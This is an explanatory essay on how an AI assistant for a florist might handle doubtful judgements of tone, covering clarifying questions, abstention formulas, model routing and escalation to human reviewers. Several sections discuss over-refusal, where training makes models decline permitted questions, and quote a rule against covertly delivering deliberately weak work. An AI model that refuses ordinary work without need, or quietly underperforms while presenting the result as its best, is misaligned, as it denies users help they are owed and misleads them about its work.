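When the florist's assistant has low confidence in its reply to the customer who joked about her late father, it can pass her to a person, but that is usually the slowest of its seven options. The others have different drawbacks for her, such as having to answer a question or getting a blander reply.

Some of the options make little sense for that customer, so here is a second case. The assistant also helps customers word the cards on wreaths. A man ordering a wreath for his brother writes, "Something short, please. He couldn't stand a gloomy funeral." He may want a joke on the card or only want to avoid a mournful verse.

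| Option | What the assistant might do about the card | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | Ask whether he would like something funny | An interruption, and a long wait if he is writing by email |
| Offer two versions | Write a light line and a plain one | Reading and comparing both |
| State the assumption | Write a light line and explain that it took "gloomy" as a hint | Very little, if he can still correct it |
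| Use a neutral register | Write a plain line | Possibly a duller card than he wanted |
| Decline in part or whole | Write a plain line and tell him that it won't write a joke | Some or all of the help he came for |
| Pass the case to a stronger model | Have a larger model write the card | Usually a short delay |
| Pass the case to a person | Leave the card to the florist | Minutes to days |

### Matching the option to the doubt

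If the assistant lacks context, it should ask whoever has it, unless the question itself could do harm. The brother knows what he wants, and his answer would change the card. But asking the bereaved daughter whether she would like a joke about her father could be worse than either a wry reply or a plain one. In that case the assistant has to look for context elsewhere, such as in her earlier emails, or do without it.

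A question is worth asking only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose there is again a 40% chance that a joke would offend, with a loss of 10 for an offensive joke and 4 for a needlessly plain line. Without asking, the assistant should write the plain line, at the expected loss of 2.4 worked out earlier. If it asks and the answer is right 90% of the time, that loss falls to:

(0.4 × 0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 4) = 0.64

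The question therefore saves 1.76, and the assistant should ask it if the burden of interrupting him is smaller than that. An answer such as "whatever you think best" would save nothing.

A saved preference can make it unnecessary to ask the user about tone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. This suits everyday conversation, but someone who likes a chatbot to joke may not want jokes in the message on a funeral wreath.

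When a rule is unclear, the shop's owner needs to decide, but she is probably not in the conversation. The assistant can write a plain line for now and record the gap for her. If she spends half an hour writing a rule, and each unsettled case would otherwise take her five minutes, the rule saves her time after six cases.

When people would disagree about the card, offering two versions lets the brother choose without having to describe the tone he wants. Some of the mourners will still dislike the card, but he has more right to make that choice than the assistant does.

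The daughter can't sensibly choose between two replies from the shop, so the florist has to decide what her shop sends and take responsibility for it. OpenAI faces the same problem on a larger scale when it sets its models' default behaviour. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's rules, and the company adopted some changes where they didn't. A survey can inform a default, but the company still has to choose one, and its choice may not suit a particular customer.

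A stronger model helps mainly when the weaker one is bad at the task. It may interpret a veiled complaint better, but it has no more information than the weaker model about the daughter's mood or the shop's unwritten policy, whereas the florist at least knows the policy.

### Assumptions and neutral replies

Stating an assumption is often the quickest option. The assistant could give the brother a light line and add, "I've kept this cheerful because you said he disliked gloomy funerals. I can make it plainer." The note takes the brother a few seconds to read, and if the guess is wrong, he knows what to correct.

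Stating an assumption helps only while a correction is still possible. The assistant can state one when it shows him a draft, but a note sent after the shop has printed the card is too late. Stating an assumption can also be tactless. The daughter would find it strange to read "I have assumed that you are too upset for humour" in a refund email.

A neutral register avoids the worst mistakes without taking up anyone's time, but it can still be the wrong tone. "We regret any inconvenience caused" sounds neutral in a reply about a late parcel but cold in one about a funeral. For the daughter, a short, sincere apology with no joke is probably best. It will seem a little stiff if she wanted to share the joke, but it is unlikely to hurt her.

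### Ways of declining

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum that also includes expressing uncertainty and giving conflicting conclusions. Its list of five forms of abstention comes from earlier work. Suppose the daughter asks, "Was it awful of me to joke about Dad?"

| Form of declining | Possible reply |
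|---|---|
| Saying that it can't help | "I'm not able to help with that." |
| Rejecting the question | "I don't think 'awful' is a fair way to put it." |
| Giving several views without choosing | "Some families would smile at it, and others would find it hard to hear." |
| Answering cautiously with a disclaimer | "It sounded affectionate to me, but I can't know how your family took it." |
| Saying that it lacks knowledge or certainty | "I don't know your family well enough to say." |

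These replies would feel very different to her, although a test that counted only refusals could give them all the same score. The cautious answer is probably the kindest, because it responds to her question and is honest about what the assistant can't know. None of the five forms is a clarifying question, even though Wen and colleagues count an ambiguous or incomplete query as a reason to abstain.

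They propose three scores for deciding when to abstain, each from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is (a), how confident the model is in its response (c), and how well the query and response fit human values (h). The degree of abstention, r, is then:

r = 1 if any score is 0

r = 0 if all three scores are 1

r = M(a, c, h) in all other cases

The system abstains fully at r = 1 and answers normally at r = 0. The developer chooses M, which could be a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of thresholds. Because r should fall as the scores rise, a developer who uses an average has to subtract it from 1.

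The choice of M can change whether the system answers. Suppose the daughter's question scores 0.3 for answerability, since nobody could settle it from her message, and 0.9 on each of the other two. If M is the average, 0.7, then r = 0.3. If M is the lowest score, 0.3, then r = 0.7. A system that abstains when r is above 0.5 would answer her under the first formula and abstain under the second. The lowest score is safer here, because averaging lets the two high scores offset the low one, and the system then answers a question that has no clear answer.

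Values of r between 0 and 1 represent partial abstention, in which a reply both answers and abstains. Wen and colleagues give the example of a model that says it can't answer and then guesses. Dividing the request is a better way to abstain partially. The assistant can refund the daughter at once, apologise, and leave out any remark about her father. If it sent her whole message to the florist because of the joke, she would have to wait for a refund that nobody disputes.

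The assistant should also be open about what it leaves out. If the brother asks for a joke and the assistant decides not to write one, a plain line with no explanation would look like a failed attempt at humour. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule against this from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not pass off deliberately weak work as its best. If nobody asked for a joke, as in the reply to the daughter, leaving one out hides nothing.

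### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to thezvi's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one default in the February 2025 version was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) sets out five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines. Users and developers can override a guideline without saying so. For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

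In the florist example, these levels determine whose rule applies. If a serious tone is only a guideline, the assistant could treat the daughter's own joke as permission for a lighter reply. If the florist has told the assistant never to joke about death, her instruction outranks anything the daughter says. But the levels don't help the assistant tell whether the daughter's joke was an invitation.

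The same version links clarifying questions to the risk of misunderstanding a task, as when a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files. OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. By that standard, a system has more reason to ask before printing a joke on a wreath card than before drafting one.

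OpenAI released a substantial revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the revision in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* summarises the new guidance on ambiguous requests. The model should cover the plausible meanings if it can, check when the person might regret the request, and ask for clarification as needed. Under this guidance, the model might offer two versions of the wreath card.

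The 2026 revision also changed how OpenAI handles tone. In February 2025, the company described its models' default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". It has since retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the revision's release note, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Infobae reports that OpenAI did this because it thinks style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence for those preferences. Objectivity remains a firmer default. A model may take a particular perspective if someone explicitly asks for it, but shouldn't do so merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

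Following the user's preferences makes sense for a regular user with a long history. The daughter has given the assistant only two sentences, and it is unclear how to read them. With so little evidence, a model will fall back on the manners it learned in training, which Eriksson and colleagues' survey comparison suggests are often close to American ones. A developer who serves mostly strangers therefore still needs to specify a default tone.

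Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, published on January 21, 2026. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules. It wants Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request, taken "neither too literally nor too liberally", without assuming too much about what the person really wants, and to "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so Claude can sometimes offer options instead of asking.

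Under the constitution, Claude should also generally follow a restrictive instruction from an operator (a business that builds products on Claude) if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. One of Anthropic's examples is an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even when a user asks. A florist who gave that instruction would keep the assistant from joking about the daughter's father, but might also keep it from acknowledging her loss. A narrower rule about jokes would work better.

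Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the operator isn't in the conversation, so Claude can't count on asking the florist what an unclear rule means and has to act on its best reading. If she wants to decide such cases herself, she has to build a way for Claude to reach her.

The companies' published positions differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI ranks instructions and, in its 2026 revision, emphasizes covering several meanings and making assumptions visible. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement of the single most plausible meaning. It also warns against excessive caution, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". In its 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict, but those rules mostly concern serious harms, so the difference hardly affects tone.

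A developer could not test "genuine ambiguity" or clarification "as needed" as a threshold. thezvi argues that many of the examples in OpenAI's revision have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for judgements of tone, because a model can learn from an obvious example that it should sometimes ask, but not whether a 40% chance of offending somebody is high enough to justify asking.

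The documents also describe intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, so a florist who has read both documents still has to test what her assistant does.

### Routing sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

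OpenAI passes cases to a stronger model on a large scale in its handling of distressed users. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, ChatGPT became a single system that automatically switches between a fast model, GPT-5 Instant, for simple messages and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, for harder ones.

OpenAI also used a router, a program that chooses between models, to send sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. According to OpenAI, these included messages that showed signs of acute distress. The trigger was therefore what the user seemed to be going through. In describing the routing, OpenAI doesn't mention the model's confidence in its own answer.

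OpenAI reversed this routing on October 3, 2025. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect distress more accurately, calm conversations and point people to crisis services. OpenAI claimed the model now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. If a user had chosen automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, the router would now send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant to get users help sooner.

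The change makes sense if the claim is true, because waiting may harm a person in distress. A florist who sends every funeral order to a stronger model should compare the two models again whenever she updates the cheaper one.

However, the release note gives no figures to support the company's claim that the faster replies were as good. It doesn't report how many distressed users the router missed, how many others it diverted by mistake, or how the company compared the two models' answers. Even if average quality was equal, the faster replies could have been worse in the rarest and most dangerous cases.

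The router also has to detect distress before any model can respond to it. This requires judging tone, and people often hide distress behind a joke. A router as poor at detecting veiled feelings as the model in the small politeness test described earlier would miss a message like the daughter's, and the quality of the model meant to receive it would make no difference.

Routing can also override a user's choice of model. Someone who had selected another non-reasoning model could receive an answer from GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI promised to tell users which model was active when they asked, but a user who didn't notice the switch would have no reason to ask. This matters little for most messages, but an unexplained change in the style of the replies could unsettle someone who is upset, and a short notice might help.

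OpenAI retired both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026. It didn't say in its retirement note which model would take over conversations with distressed users, so the October 2025 arrangement is a documented example but not a description of how ChatGPT works now.

### The cost of asking and refusing too often

A system can also fail its users by declining too often. Wen and colleagues describe several studies from 2024 in which researchers trained models on examples of when to decline. Two found that this training made models wrongly refuse more questions. In one of the two, training only a small number of added parameters reduced the problem. Another study found that a few safety examples reduced harmful answers without affecting general ability, but too many made the model overly defensive.

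Even a fairly good uncertainty score leads a system to withhold many right answers. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2, an old model family. A model tuned with human feedback answered 84.4% of trivia questions correctly. The researchers then discarded the answers with the highest uncertainty, measured by how much repeated answers differed in meaning. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

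| Share of questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 92.6% | 10 | 15 |

At both levels, more than half of the withheld answers were right, so declining a quarter of the questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as withholding a right one. Tomani and colleagues' abstract describes gains of 2% to 8% from sacrificing "only a few highly uncertain samples", but the 8% gain on trivia required declining one question in four.

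The same study suggests that detecting missing information requires a different signal. Counting hedging words such as "perhaps" hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53, but it identified about half of the questions that had no answer. A developer might therefore use hedging to decide when to ask for more information and another score to decide when to escalate. Questions about tone usually have some defensible answer, so this approach would need testing on them first.

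To find out whether a model asks questions when it should, a developer needs to measure how often it fails to ask about unclear requests and how often it asks needlessly about clear ones. Tomani and colleagues measured refusals, which are only a rough guide to either rate.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 card orders are unclear, and the assistant would guess the wrong tone for half of them. A wrong card takes 20 minutes to put right, and answering a question takes the customer one minute. A selective assistant asks about 40 of the unclear orders and, by mistake, about 95 of the clear ones. For simplicity, assume that every answer is accurate and that clear orders never go wrong.

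| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong cards | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 25 | 500 |
| Ask selectively | 135 | 5 | 235 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the selective assistant's questions are needless, yet it loses less than half as much time as one that never asks. Always asking is the worst policy, even though it prevents every mistake. If each question took three minutes instead of one, asking selectively would be slightly worse than never asking. A question is therefore much easier to justify in a live chat than in an email the customer may not see until after the printer's deadline.

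OpenAI's product changes suggest that users find extra caution tiresome. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. Two weeks later it cut down on teasing phrases such as "If you want…". OpenAI's notes on these changes describe its own product and include no measurements, but they are still a reason not to end every reply with a disclaimer or an offer of a different version.

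GPT-5.4 Thinking, released that month, can show a plan at the start of a long task and let the user redirect it while it works. The user can correct a wrong assumption without the model having to stop and wait. The florist's assistant could do the same by showing the brother a light draft with its assumption stated, and offering a plain version only if he objects. It should ask him directly only just before printing, if he hasn't yet approved the wording.

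## Does handing a case to a person lead to a better judgement?

The florist's threshold is based on the assumption that she will usually judge an escalated draft better than her assistant would. That is plausible when she knows the customer and has five quiet minutes, but less so when she has sixty other drafts to review.

### How much a review adds

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, scored a content moderator and a model as a single system. The model judges every comment, and a moderator with limited time checks a fixed share of them, α. Review efficiency is the share of the checked comments that the model had got wrong. If the moderator is always right:

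combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × review efficiency

The standard classifier correctly classified 92.3% of comments from Wikipedia discussions. Suppose a moderator checks 5% of the comments and corrects all the model's errors among them. If the model misclassified 40% of the checked comments, the combined accuracy is 92.3% + 5% × 0.4 = 94.3%.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which comments moderators should check. One sends the comments with the highest predicted probability of being toxic, p. The other sends the most uncertain ones, ranked by p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. The researchers tested both with five kinds of model, on Wikipedia comments like those in the training data and on comments from news sites, with moderators checking between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

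Using the model's uncertainty to choose what a moderator checks raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and the combined system's AUROC by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, the AUROC gain was larger than the gain from any change of model. The Brier score was a poor guide to which model worked best with a moderator, because choosing what to check depends on how well a model's uncertainty scores rank its mistakes above its correct predictions.

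According to the abstract, choosing comments to review by uncertainty "consistently outperforms" choosing them by toxicity, but in the appendix, choosing by toxicity gave higher accuracy once moderators could check more than about 10% of the Wikipedia comments. This is probably because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a long enough list of flagged comments contained most of the mistakes. A florist with time to check many drafts should therefore try both methods on past cases.

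The moderator in these tests was a simulation that never made a mistake. For a reviewer who is right about a share r of the cases she receives, the formula becomes:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × (r + review efficiency − 1)

In the example, the model correctly judges about 60% of the comments it sends for checking, so review improves accuracy only if the reviewer judges more of them correctly.

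| Reviewer's accuracy on the checked comments | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94.3% |
| 80% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 91.8% |

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, as the disputes among Reddit moderators suggest, so a reviewer who is excellent on ordinary cases may add little on these.

Later work has mostly continued to assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The cost formula used by Bachar and colleagues counts every escalated mistake as caught. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that experts always answer correctly. The published gains from escalation are therefore closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

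It also matters who receives the case. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) write in *CoPE* that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. Those reviewers apply policies written to minimise personal judgement, and the slower teams that can weigh an unusual case see only a tiny fraction of decisions. Two of the six authors work for Zentropi, which develops a competing automated system, and the paper gives no figures for these claims. If they are true, a frontline reviewer who receives a doubtful joke may apply the same rule that left the model unsure. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers instead.

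### When escalations outnumber reviews

Suppose the assistant escalates 30 drafts a day. Each takes the florist 5 minutes and she has two hours, so she can check 24. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes rules for institutions that receive more submissions than they can review, describes such a backlog with a simple formula:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + new work − capacity, or 0 if that is negative

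Her backlog grows by six drafts a day.

| End of day | Drafts waiting | Wait for a new draft, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 120 | 5 |

By the end of the fourth working week, a bereaved customer would wait five days for an apology. That delay is a failure even if the apology is well worded.

The florist could clear the queue by spending 4 minutes on each draft, but she would probably judge them less well. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. Overworked moderators may focus on some kinds of bad content and become less sensitive to others.

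Suppose she is right 95% of the time when she spends 5 minutes on a draft and 85% when she spends 4, and the assistant is right on 60% of the drafts it escalates. If she checks 24 drafts carefully and sends the other six unchecked, there are 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 mistakes a day. Rushing through all 30 leads to 4.5. Rushing is better only if her accuracy stays above 88%.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap that admits only as much work as reviewers have time for, however many cases arrive. The remaining cases need another route, and the paper warns that a second queue can form there. The florist could have the assistant send a plain, polite reply in the six cases where her review would help least. If she works in order of arrival, a condolence letter may wait behind a dozen birthday messages.

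Another solution is to change the threshold as the queue grows. Saketos and colleagues prove that, in their model of a queue, the best policy escalates a case when the chance of a correct answer is below a threshold that depends on the backlog. Take the florist's usual costs of 20 minutes for a mistake and 5 for a check, and say that waiting behind one other draft does as much harm as losing one more minute. With b drafts already waiting, a simplified version of their rule gives:

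threshold = 1 − (5 + b)/20

The threshold is 75% when no drafts are waiting, 50% with five waiting and 25% with ten. With fifteen waiting, escalating is never worthwhile. The full calculation also includes the delay each escalated case causes to later ones, which lowers the threshold further.

Their system learns how reliable each level of confidence is from the experts' answers. It receives a correct answer only when it escalates, so a few lucky results could make it stop escalating at an unreliable confidence level, and it would then get no evidence to correct the mistake. To avoid this, it uses the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so it escalates more at first. In simulations with medical questions, taking the queue into account helped only when experts couldn't keep up. None of the experiments involved judgements of tone.

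### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who gets only a draft and a score of 62% has to work out from scratch what is wrong. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a more informative handover, which they call guided deferral. A language model reads a written report of a spinal scan and judges whether it describes a particular kind of narrowing. If the case is uncertain, a person receives the model's probability, its best reason for thinking the condition is present, and its best reason for thinking it is absent.

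They tried this on 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 cases about which the system was least certain, roughly 5% of the test set. The procedure was:

1. The participant read the report and gave an answer.
2. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on to the next case.
3. If it differed, the participant saw the guidance and could change the answer or keep it.

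All 20 people became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply following it.

The design doesn't show how much the reasons themselves helped, because no group saw the model's disagreement without the reasons or just reread the report. Either of those might have caught some mistakes. Experienced specialists might also gain less than these participants did.

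The procedure can't correct a mistake that the person and the model share, because the case is closed when they agree. If the person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 12% of cases. That percentage could be higher for tone, because an insincere remark that sounds sincere to a model may also sound sincere to a stranger.

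The model's stated probability was probably the least useful part of the guidance, because it had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a separate classifier based on the model's internal activity. Strong and colleagues used that classifier to choose which cases to hand over in the pilot. Developers who can't correct a stated probability should leave it out of the handover.

For the daughter's refund, a good handover would contain her whole message, the order record, the draft and when she needs a reply. It would also give the reason for the doubt, such as "The joke about lateness may be an invitation to joke back, or a complaint." The florist can then look for the missing information instead of proofreading the draft.

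### Does the model's verdict sway the reviewer?

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may stick too close to it (anchoring) and may notice mainly what supports it (confirmation bias). Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians would need training about both. *Power Echoes* notes that new forms of bias have emerged where people and AI moderate together. Neither paper measures how much a visible verdict changes a reviewer's judgement of tone.

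Even a moderate effect would do harm, because escalated cases are the ones where the model's verdict is least trustworthy. If the florist is right about 80% of escalated drafts on her own and the assistant is right about 60%, adopting its verdict in a third of them would lower her accuracy to about 73%.

Anchoring would also make her records a less reliable measure of the assistant's accuracy. If her mistakes and the assistant's are unrelated, they would agree on 56% of these drafts when she judges alone and on about 71% when she copies a third of its verdicts. The assistant would appear to have improved, so a system that uses her answers to set its threshold would escalate less.

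The simplest protection is to have the person answer before seeing the model's output, as Strong and colleagues did. For yes-or-no questions, this adds only a few seconds. It works less well when the florist has to edit a draft, because the draft shows the assistant's assessment of what is suitable. She could read the customer's message and note whether a joke would be welcome before opening the draft.

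She can also test for anchoring by hiding the assistant's verdict in a random half of the escalated cases. If she agrees with the assistant more often when she can see its verdict, that doesn't prove the verdict misleads her, because the assistant may have good reasons. She would need someone else to judge the same cases without seeing her answers or the assistant's. She would then need to check whether she accepts more of the assistant's mistakes when she can see its verdict.

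### Leaving the judgement to the user

The assistant can instead tell the user that the answer may be wrong, which costs less than having a reviewer check it. It could write, "I think this line would suit the card, but I'm not certain," and leave the brother to decide. This works only if users treat the hedge as a reason to check.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to such wording. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. Each person did this in both languages.

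On average, people relied on emphatically worded answers 65% of the time. The researchers multiplied each language's reliance rate by the share of emphatic answers that were wrong on a set of exam questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Language | Relied on emphatic answers | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong emphatic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
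| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is rough, because it combines two different sets of questions and assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. It also doesn't account for how often a model sounds emphatic. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, so an average Japanese answer carries less of this risk than the table suggests.

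Japanese readers did not become proportionally more careful when answers contained more hedging. They relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because hedges are common in ordinary Japanese and so convey less doubt. A developer who tests a cautious phrase on English speakers can't assume that its translation will have the same effect. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on emphatic ones, so removing a hedge makes an answer sound more certain.

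Unlike the participants, who could look up a capital city, the brother can't look up whether the other mourners will like the card, although he knows them better than the assistant does. A hedge is a reasonable substitute for escalation when the reader can judge the matter and would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. It is a poor substitute in the shop's reply to the daughter, because "this joke may be inappropriate" doesn't make the joke less hurtful.

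### Scoring decisions when several are acceptable

To find out whether escalation improves judgements, a developer has to decide what counts as better. If the reviewer's answer is the standard, she is right by definition and every disagreement counts as a mistake by the model.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, propose asking whether the written rules could justify a decision. Both authors work for Reddit. A second language model, the auditor, reads the content, the rules and the decision, cites a rule, and assigns one of three levels:

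| Level | Meaning | Possible example from the florist |
|---|---|---|
| 1: robustly defensible | A rule clearly supports the decision | Removing a joke about death when the policy bans them |
| 2: plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could support it | Keeping a wry line when the policy allows "gentle humour" |
| 3: indefensible | No rule supports it, or the reasoning relies on ideas absent from the rules | Removing an apology because "customers dislike emotion" |

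The defensibility index is the share of decisions at level 1 or 2. The ambiguity index is the share of decisions where the auditor says the rules could also support the opposite decision.

O'Herlihy and Català applied this to more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about Reddit content, none of which affected live posts. The two main samples gave these results:

| Measure | Random sample | Sample with extra contested cases |
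|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Defensible share of apparent misses | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The auditor found that the model's approval was consistent with the rules in about four in five apparent misses, meaning cases where the model approved content that moderators removed. The auditor also found that in about 6% of decisions the model and the moderators agreed on something that no rule supported, so agreement with a person doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

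The paper's main result, a gap of 33 to 46.6 percentage points between agreement and defensibility, is too large because the paper measures agreement with F1, which gives no credit for content that both sides approved, while the defensibility index counts every decision. The contested sample contained 6,760 disagreements, so the model and the moderators agreed on about 66% of it. Using that 66% as the measure of agreement, the gap is about 21 points instead of 33.

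A more serious objection is that a model does the grading. An auditor biased towards the other model's decisions would have found many of them defensible, which is what happened. O'Herlihy and Català get this backwards in the first of their four replies, where they argue that such an auditor would have found few of them defensible.

Their second reply is the most useful. They had 121 people rate 30 cases, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with a score derived from the auditor's probabilities. That is fairly strong agreement, but 30 cases are too few to show whether the auditor is reliable for each kind of rule.

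The third reply comes from an experiment on 37,286 decisions from one forum. The auditor classed 18.2% of the decisions as ambiguous when it was given only the titles of the forum's rules. That figure fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full rules, while the defensibility index stayed at about 98%. So the auditor does respond to the text of the rules, though it could still misread them. This is also a reason for the florist to add examples to her policy on humour before she hires another reviewer.

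The last reply is that the auditor's scores vary more across repeated runs on ambiguous cases, but this is weak support because both measurements come from the same model.

The auditor also had trouble detecting false justifications. In a test with 77 of them, the paper gives two different counts, 23 and 39, for how many passed both the auditor's scoring and a check that the cited rule existed. All 39 were approvals of content that should have been removed, and they cited real rules. Approvals may be easy to defend in general, since most rules describe what to remove and an approval needs only the absence of a clear violation. This could explain part of the 80%.

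O'Herlihy and Català suggest automating decisions only in communities where at least 90% of decisions are defensible and no more than 15% are ambiguous, and sending the rest to people. In their data, this would automate 78.6% of decisions and lower the share of automated decisions that are indefensible from 5.66% to 2.72%. They call this a 64.9% reduction in risk, but a drop from 5.66% to 2.72% is a 52% reduction.

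A reply can follow the policy and still be bad, as when a policy that allows gentle humour permits a joke that leaves the daughter in tears. The florist could have someone sort the drafts she changed into those that broke her policy and those she would merely have worded differently, and record customers' complaints separately. If she mostly changes acceptable drafts to suit her own taste, her reviews take time without preventing many mistakes.

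### When nobody is there

If the assistant escalates the brother's card at 2 a.m., the florist will be asleep, and nobody will read the message before the printer starts on the wreath cards at six. A system therefore needs to know when a reviewer will next be available and what to do if that is too late. In this case, it can print the plain line, which is unlikely to offend anyone.

Some messages can't wait and have no safe default. Suppose a customer writes that night, "I don't want to be here tomorrow." She may mean she would rather miss a delivery, or she may be thinking of suicide. An article on Police1, a website for police officers, discusses almost the same words typed to a chatbot at the same hour. Its author has worked as an emergency dispatcher and helped agencies adopt new technology.

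According to the article, general chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911, the US emergency number, or silently alert the local dispatch centre. Adding that ability would be difficult. A chat service often has no reliable address for the user, so it may not know where to send help or which local centre to contact. The dispatcher also needs a way to call the user back. And a model could mistake dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note and send police to somebody's home.

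The author proposes four alternatives that keep people in charge:

- Users could create a safety profile in advance, with an address, a phone number and emergency contacts that the system may share with their permission.
- The chatbot could offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would receive a short summary and decide whether to call 911.
- Emergency centres could accept alerts from chatbots as a separate stream of data, and their supervisors would decide what to do with each one.
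- The chatbot could show buttons for calling emergency services, reaching a crisis line or contacting a trusted person.

The buttons are the most practical choice for a small business. The assistant can show them even when a crisis seems unlikely, because a customer who was only talking about her delivery loses just a few seconds if she sees a crisis number. An emergency call requires much more certainty, because sending police to her door could frighten or endanger her.

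The assistant should show the phone numbers immediately, ask her what she meant, and tell her that nobody at the shop will see the message before morning. Saying "I've passed this on to our team" would be dangerous, because she might wait for a reply instead of calling. The article is one practitioner's opinion and gives no figures, so it can't show how many people in distress would press such a button.
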